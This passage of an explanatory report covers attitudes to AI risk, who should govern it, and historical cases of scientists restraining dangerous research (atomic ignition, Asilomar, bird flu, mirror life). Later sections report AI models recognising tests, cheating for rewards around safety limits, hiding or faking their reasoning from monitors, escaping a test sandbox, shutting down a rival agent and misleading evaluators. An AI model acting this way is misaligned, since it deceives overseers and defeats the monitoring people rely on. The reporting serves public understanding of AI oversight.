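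Views also differ by workplace. Researchers at frontier companies told Field and colleagues that they often discussed AI improving itself, and most saw a clear technical path to automating AI research. Academics saw more obstacles, and one said that raising the subject at a university could get you "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers attributed the difference to having watched earlier objections fail. The sceptics replied that companies attract believers and have to impress investors, whereas academics have to satisfy reviewers. Both explanations may be true, and the 25 interviews can't establish how much each contributes.

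O'Donovan and colleagues draw on an older sociological finding that the people closest to a technology are often less certain about it than people one step removed. The wide range of worries among AI researchers in their survey fits this finding. But the company researchers in the interviews, who were closest to the technology, were more confident than the academics about where AI was heading. Working closely on a technology changes what people believe about it, but doesn't reliably make them more cautious or more accurate.

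### Where the public is more worried, and where it is less informed

Most Americans think AI is advancing too fast, although the size of the majority depends on the wording. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports a February poll that offered "not sure" as an answer. In that poll, 63% still said "too quickly", but only 19% thought the pace about right and 2% too slow, while 16% were not sure. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll that asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose the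 careful approach.

The public favored slowing AI down before most of the industry did. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute in which 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. At the time, Vox described talk of slowing down as practically taboo within the technology industry. Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not call for a slower pace until September 2026.

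People are also more negative than positive when asked about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in late June how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. More than half (52%) were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. Unfamiliarity does not explain this well, because a survey of 1,330 adults by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026 found that negative views of AI outnumbered positive ones both among people who did not use it (46% to 11%) and among heavy users (34% to 23%). Heavy users were less negative, but they may have liked AI more to begin with.

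The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and members of the American public the same questions, which makes its results easier to compare than those of separate polls. The table combines the May–June survey with an April–May survey described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
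| Share who expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Median year when AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The public is more pessimistic than the experts about AI's overall effect, but it considers a major disaster only about half as likely as they do. It also expects AI to improve much more slowly, so people who say AI is moving too fast may be underestimating its pace. The experts seem to have underestimated it too. In the April–May survey, they predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success, while the public predicted 3 hours. Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

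AI researchers and the British public agree more about AI's main harms than about its benefits. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers in their study with British adults whom the Office for National Statistics had surveyed in 2023. Both groups chose the same three leading harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. But 36% of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1% of the researchers. Researchers are better placed to know what AI can do, though they also have more reason to like it because it is their work.

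In a September 2026 CBS News and YouGov survey of 2,051 American adults, most feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). Very few wanted to stop AI development completely. Respondents preferred to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States had to develop AI faster than China. The United States can slow down and stay ahead of China only if China also slows down or is already far enough behind.

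### What employees disclosed in autumn 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on pre-training there and at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a series of posts that were viewed more than 100 million times. He said AI's builders sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers expressed more fear in private than to the press. In his account, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but thought nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to develop advanced AI first.

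Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its alignment work, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also thought that Anthropic was trying its best and that its present models posed little risk, as Anthropic had concluded in its own risk report. He feared later systems that arise when AI improves itself.

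Both men gave the public useful evidence of what insiders believe, but little new evidence about the models. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it would do under more pressure. He did say that models recognising tests had become "just a daily fact". This matters to outsiders because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test can pass and still be dangerous in use.

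A report by Axios on 24 November went further. It relied on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, many of whom doubted that the companies could safely release their strongest models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026), the sources described systems that were hard, and perhaps impossible, to contain in internal tests. They traced the trouble to two features of how the companies train and monitor models:

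- In reinforcement learning, a more capable model gets better at earning rewards by cheating, which can include getting around safety restrictions.
- Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules. The most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning completely, or wrote a misleading version that would satisfy the people monitoring them.

The insiders disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, some wanted to keep future models internal, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that a model can be dangerous even if it never leaves the company, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even though doing so was expensive. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly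 Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*.

### Reasons to doubt the warnings

Freedom Bunker introduced the Axios findings with the words "AI FUD is back" (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt). The dismissal reflects an old suspicion that warnings about AI's enormous dangers also advertise how powerful it is. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed pointed out that companies that need investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Warnings about future systems can also draw attention away from present ones. In the Vox article, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large technology companies, observed that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with a qualifier, such as a threshold that exempted everything already on sale.

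This suspicion fits company executives better than it fits Coxon. He gave up money by leaving after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he accused OpenAI as well. Investors did not obviously reward Anthropic for the November report either. The company's shares fell below their offer price for the first time in early trading on the day the report appeared, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall.

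However, sincere warnings can still be inaccurate. Coxon and Hubinger both work in a field where colleagues share their fears, and like-minded people can lead one another to overestimate a risk. The Axios sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they saw or ask how many of their colleagues disagree. Their specific claims about cheating and hidden reasoning deserve more weight than their general alarm, because an external evaluator with enough access could confirm or refute those claims. Hubinger's 10% estimate is a personal judgement, and no test of a current model could show it to be right or wrong.

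### Who should decide

Even if developers published everything they knew, somebody would still have to decide how much danger is acceptable. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* describes a company's choice of who may use its best models as a new form of power, and calls it uncomfortable that private firms hold so much of it. The article also discusses drawbacks of letting governments force a company to sell. Philosophers of science have argued for much longer about the underlying question of who should steer research.

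The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the classic case for letting scientists direct their own research in *The Republic of Science* (1962). He imagined a group assembling a very large jigsaw puzzle. If one person directed the others, the group could achieve little more than the director could alone. It would do better if everyone worked in sight of everyone else and responded to each new piece. Polanyi thought scientists coordinate in this way, reading one another's results and choosing the problems they are best placed to solve next. He argued that nobody understands all of science, but each scientist can judge the neighbouring fields, and these overlapping judgements maintain common standards.

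Polanyi's argument explains how to make discoveries efficiently, but it gives no reason to expect that scientists responding to one another's discoveries will stop short of one that endangers everybody else. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves, as molecular biologists did at Asilomar in 1975, although they left the public out. Frontier AI also lacks the openness that Polanyi's argument requires, because companies hide their work from one another. Many AI researchers do not feel that they govern their own field. Most of those surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting the field's priorities.

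Philip Kitcher gave the public a much larger role in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He calls science "well-ordered" if its priorities and limits match those that an ideal group of representatives would choose. The representatives start with their own preferences and revise them after experts explain what research could achieve and what it might cost, and after learning what other people need. They then agree on a list of outcomes to pursue, experts estimate which projects would best achieve them, and the group settles any remaining disagreements. Kitcher opposed a simple vote on research because he thought it would favour the short-term wishes of uninformed majorities.

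The difficulty is choosing which experts explain AI to Kitcher's representatives. The representatives need reliable estimates of the risk, but *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledged that experts had reached no consensus on how likely a loss of control was. The same representatives might want a moratorium if they learned about AI from Hubinger and see no need for one if they learned from Dietterich. Whoever picks the experts could therefore largely determine the result. And since the ideal discussion never takes place, a government or company can always claim that the discussion would have supported its plans.

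A third line of thought is the argument from inductive risk. In 1953, the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so scientists must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand much stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

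A simple calculation shows why this matters for AI. Let *p* be the probability that a new step in development causes a catastrophe, *B* the benefit lost by refusing a safe step, and *H* the harm done by taking a dangerous one. Going ahead is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pH*, or

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *H*).

The highest acceptable risk is 10% if the harm is nine times as large as the benefit, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as large. Two people who disagree in this way about the size of the harm would reach opposite decisions even if both accepted the 5% median from the AI Impacts survey, and no further research on AI could show which of them had valued the harm correctly.

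Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do, much as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. This division of labour is good but incomplete, because judgements about evidence also enter at earlier stages, as Heather Douglas argued in 2000. Pathologists who studied the same rat liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours, and their choices affected how dangerous the chemical dioxin appeared. A developer faces similar choices when it decides whether an agent's odd behaviour counts as an attempted escape or a harmless bug. People who rely on a published probability may not see these choices.

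Rudner's argument that technical knowledge cannot settle how much risk is acceptable leaves open who should decide. At present, the people who carry most of the risk have little part in the decision. *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (University of Queensland, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists by researchers at the university and MIT. The specialists judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable, but gave developers and governing bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the dangers.

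### What the public has been able to decide

Elections give voters the most power, because they determine who writes national law. But a voter has to choose one candidate for every issue. The AP-NORC poll found that before the November 2026 midterm elections, two-thirds of American adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the subject. Voters also disagreed about who should be in charge. In the Fox News poll, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

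Elections are also slow, and an American election cannot bind a developer in China. After the Axios report, Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year, and Representative Greg Casar wanted Congress to hear directly from the worried employees. A hearing could make some private information public.

Local ballots gave some voters a more direct say. On 3 November 2026, towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry lost almost all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). These votes can stop or delay data centres, which AI developers need to house their chips. But they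 don't determine what anyone trains on those chips, and a company that loses in one town can look for another. The votes are also poor evidence of what voters think about losing control of AI, since opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

Citizens' assemblies come closest to Kitcher's ideal. Organisers select members of the public at random, let them question experts, and ask them for recommendations. In early 2024, Belgium brought together 60 people to discuss how the European Union should approach AI. They could discuss broad questions that a ballot on a data centre leaves out, but they had no power to change the law, and negotiators had already agreed on the main text of the EU's AI Act in December 2023. An assembly can have more influence if a government commits to a next step. Ireland's assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion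 law in 2017, and parliament put the matter to a referendum, which passed the following year.

Companies have run their own consultations. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results and later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for Claude. The company decided which of the participants' principles to adopt in its products, and it did not ask them whether to build more capable models or how quickly.

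## How scientists judged and limited their own dangerous research before AI

The people who do the work at AI companies largely decide how fast to build more capable models, because neither elections nor consultations have let the public decide. Other scientists have been in a similar position. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb, had to judge whether an explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. Biologists have since tried to restrain their own research on splicing genes between species, making bird flu more transmissible, and building organisms out of mirror-image molecules.

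### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer met in Berkeley to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If fusion in each patch of air heated the next one enough to start fusion there, the reaction would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending the human race.

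Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, the physicist who first worked through whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bethe quickly found this "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later asked Emil Konopinski to do a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory. Bethe said the answer was completely clear before the first test in July 1945, when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would burn.

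A fire can spread through the air only if fusion adds energy faster than the air loses it. Very hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons give off radiation, which escapes easily because air is transparent. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report in August 1946. They did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they chose assumptions that would overstate the danger, such as that two nuclei react whenever they touch and that all the energy released stays where it is.

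Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where losses were about 1.6 times gains. But according to the report's summary, reprinted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, reaching that temperature would take bombs that "greatly exceed the bombs now under consideration". Heating a large enough volume of air would require splitting more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms, of which about one kilogram split. In a public explanation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) put the temperature of the air around a real bomb at only about a million degrees. That is cooler than the centre of an ordinary star, where even the most likely reactions of this kind take millions of years.

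The 1946 report nevertheless ended by calling for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. By then, five atomic bombs had exploded. In October 1945, Teller had written to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from what they knew.

In a better-known account, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote after interviewing Compton in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the number as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Bethe rejected the story, saying that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was no chance whatever of ignition. The 1946 report supports neither number, because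 it doesn't give a probability of disaster. If Compton did set a threshold, he was deciding for everyone alive how much risk to accept, and he couldn't have settled that by calculation, for the reason Rudner gave about inductive risk.

Bethe was right about the physics, but how the physicists satisfied themselves of this is harder to defend. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, points out that wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so an ordinary academic paper gets more outside scrutiny than this calculation did. The physicists also had reason to welcome a reassuring answer, because they thought their country needed the bomb. People in every other country were equally at risk and had no say.

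Ord's best evidence that outside review mattered is a mistake scientists at Los Alamos made in 1954. They predicted that Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test, would yield five megatons, because they assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute nothing. It contributed more than the other form, and the bomb was three times as powerful as predicted. They had spent longer on this calculation than on the earlier one about the atmosphere, and they knew more about fusion by then.

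The possibility of such a mistake can matter more than the risk that a calculation reports:

*P*(disaster) = *P*(sound) × *P*(disaster if sound) + *P*(flawed) × *P*(disaster if flawed).

Suppose a calculation puts the risk at three in a million if it is sound, but has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then about thirteen in a million, and most of it comes from the chance of a flaw. These numbers are only illustrative, and the comparison with Castle Bravo has limits. An error of a factor of three would still have left a 1945 bomb far short of igniting the atmosphere. The physicists who studied ignition had also deliberately exaggerated the danger, whereas the Bravo team was trying to predict the actual yield.

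Ord suggests that the project could have kept its secrecy and still assigned one group to make the strongest case against going ahead and another to analyse the problem independently. Telling a political leader might have achieved less. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a chain reaction could be controlled with certainty. Hitler occasionally joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

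Before the Second World War, when nuclear physics was still open, some physicists tried and failed to stop one another from publishing sensitive results. In March 1939, Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met to decide whether to publish evidence that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted that he was outvoted. Szilard had also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris not to publish, but it did so in March and April. This was a clear case of the unilateralist's curse, in which one group acting alone can undo the restraint of the others. On 29 April, German officials met secretly to discuss fission. Secrecy worked better once governments took over the research, but it also excluded people who might have questioned the work.

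### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often different species. In June 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about her plan to put genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg in alarm. Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Mertz was herself uneasy about genetic engineering and told Berg she would not go on. Pollack could object in time because Mertz had described the experiment beforehand.

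Other researchers soon spliced genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and participants at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. Berg chaired the resulting committee. In July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined genes from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself. The eleven signatories also asked for an international meeting early the next year and for guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They acknowledged that the danger was only potential and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile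 research.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that researchers universally observed the pause, although many had protested. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end it. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the pause.

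The conference agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than good laboratory habits, such as not eating at the bench. The highest required airlocks, showers on leaving and filtered air. Researchers could also use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. The conference deferred experiments that seemed too dangerous for any existing facility, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

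The NIH turned these proposals into detailed guidelines in July 1976. One category of bacteria had to be so weak that, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Berg and his colleagues had expected to revise the rules as they learned more. The evidence was reassuring, and the NIH began to relax the rules substantially in 1979.

### Why the pause held, and what it left out

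NIH funding helped enforce the Asilomar rules. Politicians proposed laws in the 1970s, but the National Library of Medicine reports that none passed. The NIH could influence most of the field without a law because it paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. Researchers were also used to following the advice of its committees.

Containment let scientists end the pause. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that a precautionary ban can end safely only if researchers can study the danger without exposing people to it. Aircraft makers, for example, tested whether phones interfered with a plane's electronics by running take-off and landing procedures on the ground with no passengers aboard. Biologists at Asilomar could likewise study an altered bacterium in a sealed laboratory and adjust the rules according to how it behaved.

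Guttinger thinks this strategy does not transfer to editing human embryos, for which scientists proposed a similar ban in 2015. Nobody can learn everything an edit does to a person without first creating that person. The 2015 ban also failed to stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who in 2018 announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited.

Historians have criticised the Asilomar participants more for what they left out. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by calling recombinant DNA possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, then excluded biological warfare from the discussion. One working group wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes. Berg and Baltimore resisted, and the conference adopted a vaguer sentence saying some experiments should not be done with the containment then available.

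Asilomar's omission of biological weapons looks worse now than it did then. Cobb (2025) notes in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the Soviet Union already had a secret programme to develop them with recombinant DNA. The biologist Matthew Meselson, who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon American biological weapons, did not attend the conference. Still, a stronger statement from Asilomar would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme. Scientists who wanted to keep their field open could restrain one another, but they had no power over a government prepared to break a treaty in secret. The programme carried on after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975, the following month.

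The choice of participants also narrowed the discussion. According to Cobb, Berg appears to have selected most of them himself. Nobody attended from Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists who had warned about genetic engineering. One of its members said that sending a lone critic to a conference of 150 people would have been "a set-up".

In *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, Brandt (2025) places the Asilomar conference within a wider debate that had begun in the 1960s. Some prominent biologists had speculated about cloning people or breeding them for intelligence, and critics in West Germany saw a revival of Nazi eugenics. Asilomar narrowed this debate about the purpose of biology to the safety of laboratory workers and the public. Brandt also writes that the meeting took place largely behind closed doors. Sixteen journalists did cover it, but nobody represented the people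 who might have to live with the results.

The scientists had an interest in settling the matter themselves. Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote in 1995 that openness and agreement among researchers had helped them avoid restrictive legislation. This motive predates genetic engineering. When the physicist Percy Bridgman warned in 1946 that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea, his main fear was that the public would turn on science and suppress its freedom if scientists looked careless. Scientists who want to keep regulators away have a reason to define the danger as one they can manage themselves, though that motive does not make their safety rules bad.

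The scientists were also acquiring a financial interest. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the pause. The inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed the letter asking others to wait. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. When laboratories raced to clone the gene for insulin, researchers at Boyer's university broke the new rules. Yi sees little evidence in these commercial races that anyone effectively regulated the technology. The NIH's main sanction, withholding funds, was also useless against a company that did not need them.

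The strongest defence of Asilomar is that it gave scientists time to assess a hypothetical danger while delaying valuable work by only months. They started with strict rules and loosened them as evidence came in. The National Library of Medicine credits the guidelines with avoiding potential problems while leaving researchers as much freedom as possible, and Berg later suggested that early caution contributed to the technology's success. Critics who wanted a broader debate have to explain how it could have produced usable laboratory rules within a year. But because recombinant DNA turned out to be much safer than its inventors had feared, Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to pause and then resume, not whether they could have given up the technology for good if the evidence had confirmed their fears.

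### Bird flu and the funder's veto

In 2011, two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. The researchers hoped to learn which wild strains might start a pandemic, while critics feared that an accident or a copycat would start one. The main argument began only after the teams had finished and sent their results to *Science* and *Nature*.

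In December 2011, an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out details that could help someone repeat the work. The following month, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on this kind of research, which ended up lasting a year. During the pause, a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by influenza specialists, favoured full publication. The advisory board then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in full by June 2012. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad, and it granted one.

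The researchers who had declared the pause also ended it, in January 2013. They had used the time to explain the work's benefits and to let governments review their rules, but had never promised to stop the research if others remained unconvinced. Like the molecular biologists, they chose who took part in the discussion and decided when it had gone on long enough.

The second halt came from the funder. In 2014, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at American government laboratories revived the argument, and in October the White House suspended new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The halt lasted until December 2017, and scientists could not end it themselves. The NIH paid an outside company, Gryphon Scientific, for a long study of the risks and benefits.

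Experts disagreed widely about the danger. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014 that each year of such work in one laboratory carried a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier, who knew his own laboratory best but also had his research at stake, replied that an accident there would infect someone who then passed on the virus less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure amounts to one pandemic every 10,000 years, which is more than three million times as often. They had started from the accident records of other high-security laboratories, whereas Fouchier had multiplied together the effects of his own laboratory's precautions. His method accounts for real safeguards but assumes that they will not fail together.

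When funding resumed, a committee in the US health department had to review the riskiest proposals before they could be funded. The department did not publish the committee's membership or reasoning, so outsiders could not judge the quality of its reviews. In 2019, *Science* reported that the government had approved work in Fouchier's and Kawaoka's fields without announcing it.

The rules have remained unsettled. In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a broader policy that was due to take effect a year later. Just before that date, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend federal funding for this kind of dangerous research until they had. The deadline passed without a new policy. Trump also asked for a plan to deal with research that the government does not fund, because withholding grants cannot stop a laboratory with other funding.

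### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. Natural proteins are made of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would reverse both. No such organism exists, but chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules. These may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

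In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, could cause exceptional harm. They also published a supporting technical report of about 300 pages. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. The viruses that normally kill bacteria would probably not infect them either. The scientists thought nobody could build mirror bacteria for at least a decade. They recommended that nobody try, and that funders refuse to pay for such work, unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

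The signatories included researchers who had wanted to build mirror cells. Kate Adamala, of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards one with American government money but stopped. Unlike the physicists of 1942, the group also published its reasoning in full, so immunologists and ecologists anywhere could look for mistakes.

At the start of 2026, restraint was still voluntary, and no treaty specifically prohibited mirror life. Scientists had continued the discussion in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The main dispute was over where research should stop. Few people defended building a mirror bacterium, but some steps towards one have other uses. A mirror version of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, could produce mirror-image drugs cheaply, but it would also remove a major obstacle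 to a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror life was too remote to justify stopping research on the molecules.

Refraining from building mirror bacteria has required little sacrifice so far, because no company sells a product that depends on them and no laboratory was about to finish making one. Restraint will be harder if a profitable technique makes them feasible to build.

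### Which of these conditions AI shares

The earlier cases differ in ways that help explain why restraint went further in some than in others. The table compares them with frontier AI development.

| | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Bird flu | Mirror life | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratories** | One successful wartime programme | Few in 1974, many within years | Few, specialised | None able to do it yet | A small group of companies |
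| **Funding** | Government | Mostly public, then also private | Mostly public | Public and charitable | Mostly private |
| **Commercial stakes** | None during the war | Small at first, large by 1976 | Small | Small so far | Very large |
| **Detection by outsiders** | Explosions are obvious, preparations less so | Difficult before publication | Difficult before publication | Difficult before publication | Data centres are visible, the work inside them is not |
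| **Hazard** | A single explosion | Certain experiments within a general technique | A class of experiments | One kind of organism | A general capability |

The small number of frontier AI developers makes restraint easier. The 39 influenza researchers could arrange a pause partly because they knew nearly everyone who did the work, and the heads of the leading AI companies are few enough to meet in one room. The specialised chips that AI developers need are also easier to find than a flask of bacteria. But outsiders cannot tell from seeing a data centre what its owner is training there. Biologists could usually expect to learn of a breach of a pause when a rival published, whereas AI companies keep much of their most important work private.

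Funding is much less favourable to restraint in AI than it was in molecular biology. The NIH could discipline most American molecular biologists because it paid them and did not profit from their discoveries. The closest equivalents in AI are investors and suppliers of computing power, who lose money if development stops. Molecular biologists agreed their rules before commercial money arrived in their field. After 1976, patents and start-ups gave scientists working on recombinant DNA reasons to hurry, and the NIH's authority no longer reached everyone. AI in 2026 is further along the same path.

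Whether dangerous work can be separated from other research may matter even more. Berg and his colleagues could describe the experiments they wanted to stop in a few lines, and other researchers could carry on. Work to create a mirror bacterium can be singled out in the same way. An AI developer often can't isolate the work that produces a dangerous capability, because the training that makes a model better at writing software can also make it better at breaking into computers. A moratorium would therefore have to cover work that is valuable for other reasons, as a ban on mirror ribosomes would.

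Asilomar's method of ending a pause is also harder to copy for AI. Scientists made the first recombinant DNA experiments safer by using weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory, whereas customers pay for AI agents that can operate in the outside world. Developers can test a model in a sealed environment, but OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026, and models can recognise tests. Companies also use unreleased models in their own research, so the models are already in use while they are being studied.

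## How AI companies assess the risk of their own models

Anthropic's staff were already using its most capable models when the company assessed the danger from them in the summer of 2026. It published its conclusions on 14 August in a *Risk Report* (2026), a document in which a developer argues that the danger from its models is low enough. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) had tried out the format the year before and rated the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating to "low".

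### How Anthropic built its case

Anthropic's staff first chose three possible disasters to consider: a model might pursue aims its developers never intended while it handles important work, AI might automate research and development well enough to bring on dangerous advances, or someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic analyzed the first, misalignment, most formally. It judged that its own use of the models was more likely to end in catastrophe than its customers' use.

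Anthropic's researchers then tested what the models could do and how they behaved. The company pays these researchers, and they can see unreleased models and training records that outsiders cannot. In one test, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Claude Mythos 5 shut down a rival agent. Mythos 5 also misled evaluators about the quality of its work and tried to get round the limits of its test environment. According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating from February's "very low" because of such behaviour.

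The models may have recognised that they were being tested when they produced these results. A model that recognises a test can behave better than usual, or do badly on purpose so that it seems less capable. Anthropic concedes that its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks, although bad behaviour is still informative. In November the company wrote that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it", as quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

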